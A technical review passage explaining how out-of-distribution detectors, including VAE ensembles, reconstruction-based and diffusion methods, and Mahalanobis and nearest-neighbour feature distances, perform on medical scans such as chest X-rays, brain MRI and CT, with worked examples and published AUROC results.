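An ensemble of generative models can show whether an image's high likelihood is specific to one training run. Choi and colleagues trained five models with different starting weights and calculated a score called WAIC, the average log-likelihood minus its variance across the models. Suppose three models give a familiar image log-likelihoods of −98, −100 and −102, and an unfamiliar image −80, −90 and −100. The unfamiliar image has the higher average (−90 versus −100) but also a much higher variance (66.7 versus 2.7). Its WAIC is therefore lower (−156.7 versus −102.7), and the detector flags it.

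WAIC raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.075 to 1.00 with Glow models trained on CIFAR-10, and for digits from 0.42 to 0.77 with VAEs trained on clothing. This success puzzled Choi and colleagues, because in a Gaussian simulation WAIC, like the likelihood, was highest at the centre and so could not identify the typical set. Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce the WAIC results in their 2019 study. In 2018 they had also averaged the likelihoods of five Glow models without subtracting the variance, and the house numbers still had the higher average likelihood.

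A Bayesian VAE replaces the single set of network weights θ with a probability distribution over weights. By Bayes' rule, p(θ|X) is proportional to p(X|θ) p(θ), so weights that make the training scans X more likely get more probability. This distribution is too complex to calculate exactly, so a sampling algorithm draws many plausible sets of weights. The detector scores a new scan with each set and flags the scan if the scores vary widely.

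In the master's thesis *Unsupervised out-of-distribution detection in digital pathology*, Raya (2020) compared Bayesian VAEs with ordinary ensembles. Both improved on a single VAE in simple tasks but not in pathology, and in some cases the scores varied as much for familiar images as for unfamiliar ones. Raya had more success with the density of states estimator, which extends the typicality test to several statistics of the model. It learns which values of these statistics are common for training images and flags images with unusual values. With a model trained only on healthy tissue, it detected tumour tissue with an AUROC of 0.84.

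### When the decoder reproduces the anomaly

Reconstruction error can flag an unfamiliar scan only if the decoder reproduces it poorly, but decoders often reproduce unfamiliar images accurately. Xiao and colleagues found that a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 reconstructed house numbers surprisingly well, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) also describes this as an obstacle to detection with VAEs. One plausible reason is that a decoder learns edges, patches and gradients that it can combine into many images besides those in the training set.

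The size of the code also affects which scans the autoencoder can flag. In the example with two lungs, the code held one number, so the decoder could not reproduce a scan whose lungs differ in brightness. With two numbers, a network could copy both brightness values, and the squared error for (3, 7) could fall from 8 to 0. A shorter code prevents copying, but it also blurs fine detail in healthy scans. This raises their reconstruction error, so a small lesion may no longer stand out.

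A detector that also uses the KL term can still work when the VAE reconstructs unfamiliar images well, because the encoder may give an unusual image a code far from the prior. Choi and colleagues used this idea when they multiplied the KL term by 0.1 while training their clothing VAE. The lower weight encouraged more faithful reconstruction and codes further from the prior, and they report that it fixed the poor detection of digits. When Xiao and colleagues tried the same weight on a different VAE trained on clothing, the likelihood's AUROC for digits was 0.19, no better than the 0.20 they had measured with the ordinary objective.

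## How well have autoencoder detectors worked on segmentation inputs and chest X-rays?

Developers use autoencoders on medical images either to find disease or to protect a diagnostic model from unsuitable input, such as a scan from an unfamiliar machine. They find disease by training the network on scans of healthy people and treating whatever it reproduces badly as a possible lesion. Protecting a diagnostic model requires training scans of sick patients as well. The score can be identical in both cases, so the meaning of an alarm depends on the training scans.

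A pneumonia model is meant for patients who may have pneumonia, but a detector trained only on healthy chests would flag many of their X-rays, even if the model handles them well. If the hospital's software withheld the result for every flagged X-ray, it would withhold more results from sick patients than from healthy ones. A disease the model was trained to recognise should not set off the alarm, though illness can still be a good reason for one when the model has no label for it, as with COVID-19 and a classifier that offers only "normal" and "bacterial pneumonia".

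### Lesion detectors on scans from another machine

According to *Image-conditioned latent rectified flow models for 3D medical anomaly localisation*, finding disease by reconstruction assumes that the network reproduces healthy tissue accurately and that it cannot reproduce features absent from its healthy training scans. A new scanner can break the first assumption by making healthy tissue look different.

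Heer, Postels and colleagues (2021), in *The OOD Blind Spot of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, tested a VAE trained on brain MRI scans of 653 healthy people. They added artificial lesions to some scans from the same source, and also used scans of tumour patients from other machines, divided into slices with and without visible tumour. The table shows the AUROC of two scores for distinguishing each group from healthy slices from the training source. WAIC is the ensemble score that Choi and colleagues had tested on photographs.

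| Slices tested | Reconstruction error | WAIC |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar source, healthy** | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| **Familiar source, artificial lesion** | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| **Other scanners, no tumour in the slice** | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| **Other scanners, tumour** | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Reconstruction error responded to a change of scanner almost as strongly as to an artificial lesion. A doctor therefore can't tell from a high error whether the patient has a lesion or the hospital has a different machine. When the researchers mixed slices from both sources and used the error to pick out those with tumours, the AUROC was 0.72. Adjusting each scan's brightness distribution to match a reference scan, a common remedy for scanner differences, raised the AUROC only to 0.74.

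Heer and colleagues suggest using WAIC as a first filter for unsuitable scans, followed by a separate score for lesions. But such a filter would tend to remove sick patients' scans first. In the table, WAIC was higher for slices with tumours than for tumour-free slices from the same machines, and it also responded to lesions in familiar scans.

The researchers also tried to separate the two causes by looking at where the errors fell. A lesion should concentrate the error in a small region, while a new scanner should spread it over the whole brain. They measured the spread with a normalised entropy:

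H = −(r₁ log r₁ + … + rₙ log rₙ) / log n

Here rⱼ is pixel j's share of the total error and n is the number of pixels. With four pixels, shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give H = 0.12, and four equal shares give H = 1. With an AUROC of 0.65, the score detected slices with tumours less well than plain reconstruction error did.

The KL term was even less reliable. It ranked every handwritten digit as more normal than the brain slices, although reconstruction error identified the digits perfectly. Heer and colleagues found that the KL term's performance depended heavily on the network's design and training.

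### CVAD and its zero-shot extension

Guo, Gichoya and colleagues (2021), in *CVAD*, proposed a general detector for medical images. Because ordinary VAEs blur large images, they combined two. The main VAE compresses a 256-by-256-pixel image to 512 numbers and reproduces its coarse structure. The second compresses intermediate results from the first to 2,048 numbers and adds finer detail.

The researchers then trained a discriminator, a classifier that distinguishes original images from the reconstructions. The reconstructions stand in for OOD images, which developers usually don't have in advance. They differ only slightly from the originals, so the discriminator has to rely on fine detail. To score an image, CVAD rescales the reconstruction error to between 0 and 1 and averages it with the discriminator's probability that the image is not an original.

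For the chest X-ray test, Guo and colleagues used 8,851 normal films as in-distribution images and trained on 80% of them. They counted four other groups as OOD: 21,376 chest films with pneumonia or another abnormality, radiographs of filters placed in a large vein to catch blood clots, photographs of skin lesions, and photographs of birds. The baselines in the table include f-AnoGAN, which also reconstructs images, and DeepSVDD, which learns to map all normal images close to one point and measures how far a new image falls from it.

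| AUROC | Abnormal chest films | Vein filters | Skin lesions | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary VAE** | 0.487 | 0.613 | 0.604 | 0.752 |
| **f-AnoGAN** | 0.614 | 0.682 | 0.693 | 0.842 |
| **DeepSVDD** | 0.421 | 0.604 | 0.834 | 0.838 |
| **CVAD** | 0.696 | 0.703 | 0.803 | 0.863 |

CVAD did better than the ordinary VAE on every group, but it was not a reliable check on input. Its AUROC for birds was 0.863, which means that when a bird photograph is paired at random with a normal chest film, the film is scored as more unusual about one time in seven. The researchers had converted the colour photographs to greyscale, which removed a difference that simple software could have detected.

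CVAD's training data make it a disease detector, although Guo and colleagues also present it as protection against inappropriate inputs. At the threshold they chose for abnormal chest films, it flagged 64.6% of those films and 32.7% of the normal ones. If a hospital used this threshold to check 1,000 usable films, 300 of them abnormal, CVAD would flag about 194 abnormal films and 229 normal ones. All 423 warnings would be false alarms if the diagnostic model could handle these patients.

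CVAD did better in some tests with other training images. A version trained on benign skin lesions distinguished radiographs of vein filters from skin photographs with an AUROC of 0.978. The ordinary VAE reached only 0.021, so it almost always ranked the radiographs as more normal than the skin photographs. CVAD's discriminator also usually ranked them in the wrong order, with an AUROC of 0.055, but the reconstruction error from its two VAEs reached 0.995 and kept the combined score high. In the chest X-ray test, the discriminator was better at detecting skin photographs, with an AUROC of 0.809, while reconstruction error was near chance at 0.517. Averaging the two gave some protection when one failed, but a developer wouldn't know in advance which would be more reliable.

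Subtle differences were still hard to detect. When Guo and colleagues trained CVAD on one type of vein filter, it distinguished that type from 13 others with an AUROC of only 0.582. They had just 196 images of the training type, so more data might have helped.

*Anomaly Detection using Cascade Variational Autoencoder Coupled with Zero Shot Learning* (Ramasamy, Patel and Banerjee, 2023) added a network that translates an image's code into descriptive attributes. Zero-shot learning uses such descriptions to recognise classes for which a model has no training examples. The combined system was applied to skin images and chest radiographs. Attributes could in principle help distinguish illness from unsuitable input by indicating what is unusual about an image, but they would have to describe technical faults as well as medical findings.

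### AdverX-Ray and changes of X-ray machine

*AdverX-Ray* (Caetano, Viviers and colleagues, 2025) was designed to detect changes in imaging equipment. Like CVAD, it uses a VAE to produce imperfect images and trains a discriminator to tell them from real ones. Some of these images are reconstructions, which tend to lack fine detail, and others are newly generated, which often contain false detail. Training on both is meant to make the discriminator sensitive to blur as well as to added noise or texture.

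AdverX-Ray evaluates 64 random patches from a film together. Its discriminator uses batch normalisation, which rescales internal values by their average and spread across the batch, so the result depends on the patches as a group. Grouping the patches helps because a new machine may alter every part of a film slightly. If the patches varied independently, averaging 64 of them would reduce the random variation by a factor of eight, making a small common change easier to detect.

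In the first experiment, the researchers X-rayed a clock on a Philips machine. Images at a normal dose and a standard distance counted as ID, and those at five other combinations of dose, distance and exposure mode as OOD. AdverX-Ray distinguished all five from the ID images with an AUROC of at least 0.995. Glow's likelihood averaged 0.976 and an ordinary VAE averaged 0.888. Typicality, which is meant to correct the faults of likelihood, averaged only 0.167 with Glow. These tests show sensitivity to machine settings under controlled conditions, with no variation between patients.

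The second experiment used chest films from COVID-19 patients in the Valencia region, taken on 29 models of X-ray machine. The researchers trained a separate detector on films from each of the five most common machines and tested whether it could recognise films from the others:

| Training machine | VAE | Glow | AdverX-Ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Siemens** | 0.497 | 0.314 | 0.963 |
| **Konica** | 0.306 | 0.342 | 0.963 |
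| **Philips** | 0.388 | 0.189 | 0.961 |
| **GE** | 0.986 | 0.881 | 0.924 |
| **GMM** | 0.623 | 0.906 | 0.997 |

The VAE and Glow were worse than chance for several machines, so their good results with the clock did not carry over to patients. AdverX-Ray averaged 0.962, but its average FPR95 was 19.7%.

All the patients had COVID-19, so the detector couldn't separate the machines by recognising the disease. This is an advantage over CVAD's chest X-ray test, where illness itself defined one OOD group. Other differences between patients may still have helped the detector. For example, some machines may be portable units used for people too ill to stand, whose films differ in posture as well as image quality. The experiment also doesn't show how often other illnesses would cause an alarm.

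A detector like this might have flagged the software upgrade that raised Mia's recall rate in Scotland, although nobody has tested AdverX-Ray on that case. It could also flag films from a machine on which the diagnostic model works well. Caetano and colleagues measured how well AdverX-Ray recognised machines, but not whether a diagnostic model made more mistakes on the flagged films.

### Unusual scans and faulty masks in segmentation

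In segmentation, the annotation can be faulty even when the scan is normal. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Image Segmentation with β-VAE and Likelihood Regret* (Simon and Briassouli, 2026) proposes a system from the University of Twente that checks both the scan and the annotation. It combines a U-Net, a common type of segmentation network, with a β-VAE, which multiplies the KL term by a chosen factor β. This encourages the numbers in the code to represent separate properties of the image.

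The system calculates one likelihood regret for the reconstructed scan and another for the segmentation. As in Xiao and colleagues' method, regret is the rise in likelihood after refitting part of the model to a single case. High regret suggests unusual input if it is for the scan, or an unusual mask if it is for the segmentation, for example because an annotator left out part of an organ. The mask check seems most useful for data that already have expert annotations, since a new patient's scan normally has none.

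Simon and Briassouli report excellent performance on 3D scans with large distribution shifts and competitive performance with very small ones. The difference probably arises because even familiar scans have some likelihood regret, which a small shift may barely exceed. Suppose the regret of familiar scans averages 10, with a standard deviation of 3. If a large shift raises the average to 40 while the spread stays the same, the two groups hardly overlap. If a small shift raises it to 12, they overlap heavily, and with bell-shaped distributions the AUROC is only about 0.68.

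A small change may also affect details that the short code can't represent. The reconstruction then misses these details both before and after the encoder is refitted, so much of their effect on regret cancels out. Xiao and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their tests, where faces and scenes were much harder to detect than digits. "Competitive" also describes performance relative to other detectors, which may all do poorly on very small shifts.

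Simon and Briassouli describe detecting OOD annotation masks as a previously unstudied problem, but a closely related check already existed. The review *Variational Autoencoders for Medical Image Segmentation* describes how Sandfort and colleagues used VAEs to find faults in segmentation networks' outlines of the liver, kidneys and spleen. Simon and Briassouli were instead concerned with faults in human annotations.

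Sandfort and colleagues ran their segmentation networks on 12,495 CT examinations and trained one VAE per organ on the resulting masks, assuming that most were roughly correct. Each VAE reduced a mask of 64 × 64 × 64 voxels to ten numbers and reconstructed the mask from them. Organ shapes vary much less than whole scans, so a short code can describe typical ones.

The Dice score between a mask and its reconstruction then served as a measure of the mask's quality. If a mask is missing 300 of an organ's 1,000 voxels and the VAE restores the usual shape, the Dice score is 2 × 700/(700 + 1,000), or 0.82. A correct outline of an unusual organ, such as a liver after surgery, could also score badly. Conversely, if the segmentation network made the same error in most scans, the VAE would learn that error as part of the normal shape.

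Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023) ran broader tests on 3D segmentation in *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation*. They designed several tests around shifts that occur in clinics and found no method with acceptable performance. At a true-positive rate of 95%, the best general-purpose detector had an average false-positive rate of 59%, and the best method designed for segmentation averaged 31%.

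### Autoencoders and diffusion models on brain scans

Huijben, Amirrajab and Pluim (2024), in *Enhancing Reconstruction-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Brain MRI with Model and Metric Ensembles*, tested how well a simple autoencoder could work with better settings. They removed the random sampling and KL term from a VAE and trained it on slices from 720 healthy people. They then added uniform grey circles to slices from another 80 people and looked for the best way to compare each slice with its reconstruction.

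On greyscale images, the usual pixel-by-pixel error may hardly change when a lesion has the wrong texture but the same brightness as the tissue around it. Two other measures worked better. LPIPS compares features that a network trained on photographs extracts from the input and its reconstruction, and the other compares their local contrast. With both measures and two autoencoders, the area under the precision-recall curve for individual pixels was 0.66. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that belong to a circle, and recall is the share of circle pixels that the detector flags. Random scores would reach about 0.04 if every pixel in the slice counted, since an average circle covers roughly 4% of it.

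The detector therefore found much of the added material, but the test may favour the contrast measure because uniform circles have no texture. In a wider set of artificial faults, local faults such as small circles and black stripes were harder to detect than global ones such as blur, patient movement and noise. Some of the mildest faults could have passed for normal variation.

Unlike autoencoders, diffusion models do not depend on the length of a code. A diffusion detector adds noise to the image, removes it with the trained model and compares the result with the original. More noise leaves less of the original to copy. Repeating the process at many noise levels avoids having to choose one.

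In *Unsupervised 3D out-of-distribution detection with latent diffusion models*, Graham, Pinaya and colleagues (2023) adapted this method to whole head CT scans. To save memory, they compressed each scan with another network, then added and removed noise in the compressed version at 50 noise levels. They decoded the results and combined their differences from the original scan into one score.

The researchers trained on 614 head CTs and used 47 scans from a separate collection as the familiar test set. For far-OOD images, they used ten other kinds of scan, such as liver CT and heart MRI. For near-OOD images, they made 15 altered copies of each familiar test scan. They compared the method with a latent transformer, a detector that scores the likelihood of the compressed scan, which Graham, Tudosiu and colleagues (2023) described in *Latent Transformer Models for out-of-distribution detection*.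 The table shows the AUROC for both at the strongest compression:

| Test scans | Latent transformer | Latent diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Ten other kinds of scan** | 0.993–1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Top of the head missing** | 0.976 | 0.998 |
| **Strong noise** | 0.456 | 1.00 |
| **Faint noise** | 0.507 | 0.545 |
| **Left and right swapped** | 0.511 | 0.586 |

The diffusion detector was excellent at finding gross errors and could also locate some of them. It took less than 30 seconds per scan, which Graham and colleagues consider practical for a clinic. A left-right swap could put a lesion on the wrong side of the patient's head, but the detector was close to chance at finding this error, probably because the two halves of the brain look so similar.

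The amount of compression also affected detection. With the weakest compression tested, the diffusion detector still recognised most other scans but had an AUROC of only 0.035 for MRI scans of the hippocampus. Graham and colleagues attribute this to the large number of nearly black pixels, which the model could reconstruct with little error. The study counted the familiar test scans as ID, although they came from a different source than the training scans. Its results therefore concern wrong scans and processing errors, and don't show how strongly the detector responds to an ordinary change of hospital.

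### KLIP and small abnormalities during reconstruction

*KLIP* (Kheirandish, Hong and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) looks for a distribution shift while software is still producing the image. A CT scanner measures X-rays that pass through the body at many angles, and software calculates an image x from the measurements y. When the scanner measures from only a few angles, a diffusion model trained on earlier scans can fill the gaps with plausible anatomy.

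KLIP estimates the KL divergence between the model's distribution over images before any measurements, p(x), and its distribution after them, p(x|y). In a simple example, x is one number with mean 0 and variance 1, and y is x plus noise, also with variance 1. The divergence is then y²/8 plus a constant, so the variable part is 0.125 for a measurement of 1 and 2 for a measurement of 4. KLIP's score is therefore high when the measurements shift the distribution far from p(x).

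A small tumour adds little to the score for a whole scan, so KLIP calculates the divergence separately for small blocks of the image. It also uses only part of the denoising process, because diffusion models form large structures first and fine details later.

The researchers trained a diffusion model on abdominal CTs from people with healthy livers, added realistic artificial tumours to 100 test images, and simulated measurements from 24 angles. KLIP achieved an AUROC of 0.776 at distinguishing whole images with and without a tumour, compared with 0.602 for the undivided KL divergence and 0.535 for likelihood. Two standard anomaly detectors applied to the finished images scored about 0.50. KLIP also identified which blocks contained tumour, with an AUROC of 0.878.

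Like CVAD's chest X-ray version, KLIP responds to disease, but its warnings have a clearer purpose. The diffusion model that helps create the image was trained only on healthy livers, so it could reconstruct a tumour badly. A warning could prompt a radiologist to request more measurements. Training on images of sick patients as well might reduce the need for such warnings, but it would probably also make KLIP less sensitive to tumours.

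The experiment was easier than clinical use because each image with a tumour had an otherwise identical healthy copy, and because the software simulated the measurements with the same equations it later used for reconstruction. KLIP's performance also depended on its settings. Kheirandish and colleagues chose the block size and time window by testing KLIP on artificial star shapes. When they chose these settings using the tumours instead, the whole-image AUROC rose from 0.78 to 0.87 for tumours but fell from 0.86 to 0.68 for stars. They attribute this to differences in the size and shape of the abnormalities, which a hospital wouldn't know in advance.

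## Can features from a trained network reveal an unfamiliar scan?

The autoencoder detectors need a second network that models whole images. Another approach needs less computation because it reuses the diagnostic network. As this network processes a scan, it calculates thousands of intermediate numbers called features, which respond to patterns such as edges, textures or the shape of an organ. If a new scan's features differ from those of the training scans, a detector can give a warning even when the softmax confidence is high. Developers can add such a detector to a finished model without retraining it.

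Each layer of an image network typically produces a stack of feature maps, each a small grid of values for how strongly one pattern occurs at each position in the scan. Averaging each map over all positions gives one number per pattern, so a layer with 512 maps describes a scan with 512 numbers. The detector stores these numbers for the training scans and measures how far a new scan's numbers are from them.

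### Two measures of distance

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a scan lies from the training average, relative to how much the training scans vary:

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here z is the new scan's list of features and μ is the average list for the training scans. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. If the features are uncorrelated, D² is the sum of the squared differences from the average, each divided by that feature's variance.

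Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 1. A scan that lies 10 above the average on the first feature has a D² of (10/10)² = 1. A scan that lies only 4 above the average on the second has a D² of (4/1)² = 16. If the features follow bell curves, 95% of familiar scans have a D² below 6, so the detector would flag the second scan but not the first, even though the first lies further from the average.

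This behaviour is desirable according to the theory of covariate shift. But the Mahalanobis distance gives little weight to changes in features that varied a lot during training, and those changes can also be harmful.

The covariance matrix also makes the distance sensitive to unusual combinations of feature values. Suppose two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so they nearly always rise and fall together. A scan that is 2 above the average on both has a D² of 4.2, but one that is 2 above on one feature and 2 below on the other has a D² of 80, although neither value is unusual alone. For classifiers, developers usually calculate a separate average and covariance for each diagnosis and use the smallest distance.

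The Mahalanobis distance works best if the training features form a single bell-shaped cloud. Like Elton's convex hull, it can fail to flag a teenager's scan as unfamiliar if half the training scans are from small children and half from elderly adults. If a feature is near −5 for the children and near 5 for the elderly adults, its average is 0, so a teenager's scan with a value of 0 is at zero distance from the average.

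Nearest-neighbour detection avoids this problem. It uses the straight-line distance from the new scan to its k-th closest training scan, ‖z − zₖ‖. This distance is about 5 for the teenager's scan and close to zero for an ordinary scan of a child. The method doesn't assume a particular shape for the training data or need a covariance matrix.

### Silent failures in lung and liver segmentation

In *Detecting when pre-trained nnU-Net models fail silently for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation*, Gonzalez, Gotkowski and colleagues (2021) trained an nnU-Net on scans from several institutions to outline COVID-19 lesions on lung CT. They computed the Mahalanobis distance on features from the network's encoder and report that it effectively identified scans that the network outlined incorrectly.

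Segmentation networks produce far more features than classifiers do, which makes the covariance matrix very large. Woodland and colleagues report that Gonzalez and colleagues repeatedly averaged small blocks of neighbouring features until fewer than 10,000 numbers remained. Woodland's team then tested whether this was the best way to prepare the features, using four networks that outline the liver on MRI or CT.

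When they used all the features of their first MRI model, inverting the covariance matrix took about 2.6 hours and the result filled 75.5 gigabytes, which implies roughly 100,000 features. The resulting distances were useless for telling good outlines from bad ones, because they averaged about 1,200 for the training scans and about 1.5 billion for the test scans, whatever the quality of the outlines.

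The likely reason is the small number of training scans. The 337 scans can vary around their average in at most 336 directions, so the estimated variance in all other directions is practically zero. The distance calculation divides by this variance, so a trivial difference in one of those directions produces an enormous distance. Very small singular values cause the double-descent peak in much the same way.

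Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces the number of features by keeping only the directions in which the training scans vary most. Nearest-neighbour detection can use all the features because it doesn't divide by a variance. The table shows how well each method distinguished bad outlines from good ones. The first two models use the Swin UNETR network design, but the second was trained on more carefully selected scans. The third is an nnU-Net trained on the same scans as the second, and the fourth is an nnU-Net for CT.

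| AUROC | MRI model 1 | MRI model 2 | MRI model 3 | CT model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mahalanobis, all features** | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| **Mahalanobis, averaged blocks** | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| **Mahalanobis, PCA** | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| **Nearest neighbour, all features** | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| **Nearest neighbour, averaged blocks** | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
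| **Maximum softmax probability** | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.72 |

PCA helped on MRI even though it can remove useful information. In the example with standard deviations of 10 and 1, keeping only one direction would discard the second feature, and the detector would no longer flag the scan with a D² of 16. Woodland and colleagues first rescaled all features to the same spread, which keeps PCA from discarding a single feature just because it varies little, but PCA can still discard combinations of features that vary little. The gain from removing unreliable directions was apparently larger than the loss of useful information.

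For the three MRI models, nearest-neighbour scoring with averaged blocks worked best with k set to 256, although there were only 337 or 371 training scans. The score therefore measured the distance to a scan farther away than most of the training set, rather than to a close neighbour.

Some of these figures depend on very few scans. Of the 352 test scans, the second model outlined only seven badly by the researchers' definition, and the third outlined only three well. For each distance method, the table shows the best of several settings, chosen by their results on the test scans. A hospital would need its own examples of failures to choose a setting this way.

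On CT, no distance method worked well. The best result, an AUROC of 0.68, came from combining the Mahalanobis distance with UMAP, which compresses the features in a way meant to keep similar scans together. A threshold that caught 90% of the bad outlines would also have flagged 74% of the good ones.

Distances and output probabilities each did better in some cases. The maximum softmax probability did best on the first MRI model and on CT but was close to chance on the other two. A version of the first model with Monte Carlo dropout separated good and bad outlines perfectly, though on only 27 test scans.

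The distances partly reflected image properties that didn't determine the quality of the outline. Six scans with very high distances came from one patient with a large liver tumour, but the quality of their outlines varied widely. The features also grouped the training scans by the collection they came from. Within one collection, 26 scans lay far from the average, and a physician judged them to be low-resolution.

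### The best layer depends on the artefact

A detector can take features from any layer, and researchers often choose the last one before the output. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) tested this choice on chest X-rays from CheXpert in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*. They trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish an enlarged heart from a collapsed lung, added artificial objects to the test images, and calculated the Mahalanobis distance after every operation in the network.

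Grey squares were easiest to detect in the earlier layers and hard to detect in the last one. White rings were easiest to detect at a different depth. The researchers also added up the distances from several layers, giving more weight to the layers that worked best, but the best weights for one object made the other harder to detect.

They then tested two changes that occur in hospitals. For the first, they labelled half of CheXpert's frontal films by hand, trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs on films without any medical devices, and tested whether the distance could identify films with pacemakers. For the second, they trained on men's films and tested on women's, again without devices. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing these films from familiar ones, using a ResNet-18:

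| | Unseen pacemaker | Unseen sex |
|---|---|---|
| **Maximum softmax probability** | 0.584 | 0.570 |
| **Ensemble of three networks** | 0.597 | 0.583 |
| **Mahalanobis, last hidden layer** | 0.571 | 0.556 |
| **Mahalanobis, all layers except the last** | 0.714 | 0.703 |
| **Mahalanobis, best single layer** | 0.751 | 0.722 |

The last hidden layer was barely better than chance, plausibly because training tends to make the final layers keep details that help the diagnosis and lose others. For example, a network can detect fluid without representing a pacemaker in those layers.

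The results for the best layer are an upper limit, because the researchers needed the unfamiliar films to identify it. The best layer came after the network's 51st operation in the pacemaker test and after its 44th in the sex test. Adding up the scores from all layers except the last achieved most of the gain without using unfamiliar films to choose a layer, though the resulting AUROC of about 0.71 is still weak.

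Anthony and Kamnitsas propose dividing the network into four sections, each with its own detector, and giving a warning if any detector's score passes its threshold. Detectors in the later sections can then respond to pacemakers without hiding changes that are clearer in the earlier ones. However, false alarms accumulate across the detectors. If each wrongly flagged 5% of familiar films and their errors were independent, together they would flag about 19%. The researchers chose the thresholds using both kinds of unfamiliar film, so their combined result also shows what the method could achieve under favourable conditions.

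### Why a knee cannot have lung disease

The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour methods need only familiar scans. Outlier exposure also trains the detector on examples of unfamiliar ones. This should help if future outliers resemble the examples, but may help less with other kinds.

Wollek, Willem and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-distribution detection with in-distribution voting*, used outlier exposure to stop a chest X-ray model from diagnosing lung disease in radiographs of other body parts. Such radiographs can reach the model when staff label an image with the wrong body part.

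Their model was CheXNet, a DenseNet-121 trained on the NIH films to detect 14 findings. It calculates a separate probability for each finding, and these needn't sum to one because a patient can have several diseases or none. A healthy chest and a knee should therefore both get low probabilities for all 14, which makes them hard to tell apart. Wollek and colleagues added a 15th label, "no finding", for healthy chests, and trained the network to return zero for all 15 labels on images that weren't chest films.

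In use, the system accepts an image as a chest film if at least one label's probability exceeds that label's threshold, and rejects it otherwise. With thresholds of 0.1, for example, it would accept an image of a healthy chest with a probability of 0.9 for "no finding" and reject an image of a knee with a probability of 0.02 for every label.

Wollek and colleagues tested the method on three collections of radiographs: one of varied body parts, one of arms, shoulders and hands, and one of children's hands. The networks for the last two rows of the table each trained on 3,088 outliers, either everyday photographs alone or an equal mix of photographs and radiographs of varied body parts. The maximum logit is the network's largest raw score.

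| AUROC | Varied body parts | Upper limbs | Children's hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Maximum logit** | 0.675 | 0.716 | 0.786 |
| **Mahalanobis distance** | 0.973 | 0.985 | 0.988 |
| **Voting, trained with photographs** | 0.938 | 0.898 | 0.903 |
| **Voting, trained with photographs and radiographs** | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

Even when the example outliers were photographs of everyday objects, the network learned to reject many radiographs of limbs. But a network trained with only children's hands as outliers detected other children's hands perfectly and reached an AUROC of only 0.71 on varied body parts. In-distribution voting therefore depends on example outliers diverse enough to represent what the hospital will receive.

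The added training did little harm to the diagnoses. With 3,088 outliers, the average AUROC for the chest labels stayed between 0.824 and 0.833, compared with 0.830 for the original model. It fell to 0.802 when the researchers used about 218,000 photographs, nearly three times the number of chest films.

The Mahalanobis distance did almost as well without any example outliers, using features from the last hidden layer. In the study by Anthony and Kamnitsas, the same measure at that layer was close to chance at detecting pacemakers. The networks and training data differed, but the size of the gap suggests that a detector's success with hands and knees is a poor predictor of how well it will detect small changes in chest films.

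### RF-Deep and example outliers on CT

For outliers that are harder to distinguish, Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan developed RF-Deep, which checks the output of a network that outlines lung tumours on CT. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025), in *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation*, tested it on 2,232 scans. It has four steps:

1. The segmentation network outlines suspected tumours.
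2. The software cuts out four cubes, each 12.8 cm wide, around the suspected tumours.
3. It averages the features from five stages of the network over each cube, which gives 1,488 numbers.
4. A random forest calculates the probability that each cube comes from an unfamiliar scan, and the software averages the four results.

A random forest combines many decision trees, in this case 1,000. Each tree sorts the cubes by a series of thresholds on individual features. The forest learns these thresholds from labelled scans. Training on 20 lung cancer scans and 20 outliers was enough for an average AUROC above 0.90.

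RF-Deep examines the features around whatever the segmentation network outlines as a tumour, so it depends on the network mistakenly outlining one in an unfamiliar scan. The network did so in most of these scans, but it outlined nothing in about 10% of the pulmonary embolism scans and about a third of the scans in the other three main test groups. The researchers suggest automatically flagging any scan with no outline, since this happened in fewer than 3 of 98 lung cancer scans.

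The next table compares RF-Deep with two simpler detectors that use the same network's features. The linear classifier uses example outliers, but the Mahalanobis distance does not.

| AUROC | Mahalanobis distance | Linear classifier | RF-Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chest, pulmonary embolism** | 0.873 | 0.928 | 0.958 |
| **Chest, negative for COVID-19** | 0.845 | 0.924 | 0.933 |
| **Abdomen, kidney cancer** | 0.992 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
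| **Abdomen, healthy pancreas** | 0.992 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

Example outliers made little difference for abdominal scans, which the Mahalanobis distance already identified almost perfectly. They did help detect chest scans showing other diseases. The linear classifier achieved most of that improvement, so the improvement seems to come mainly from the examples and less from using a random forest.

RF-Deep's figures in this table come from detectors trained on the same kind of outlier they were tested on. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan also trained detectors with one kind of outlier left out at a time. At a threshold that classified 95% of lung cancer scans correctly, the share of outlier scans missed rose from 15% to 26% for pulmonary embolism and from 26% to 43% for COVID-negative scans. The method therefore assumes that developers can predict the likely outliers, or at least collect similar examples.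 The researchers describe it as a targeted filter and don't claim that it detects every shift.

They also tested two groups of scans that they had kept out of training. For breast cancer scans, RF-Deep had an AUROC of 0.973, compared with 0.964 for the Mahalanobis distance. For COVID-positive scans, the difference was much larger, 0.947 against 0.712. However, the COVID-positive scans came from the same archive as the COVID-negative scans used in training, so the forest may have learned something about the archive as well as the disease. The researchers argue against this because the same features were important for all the groups of outliers.

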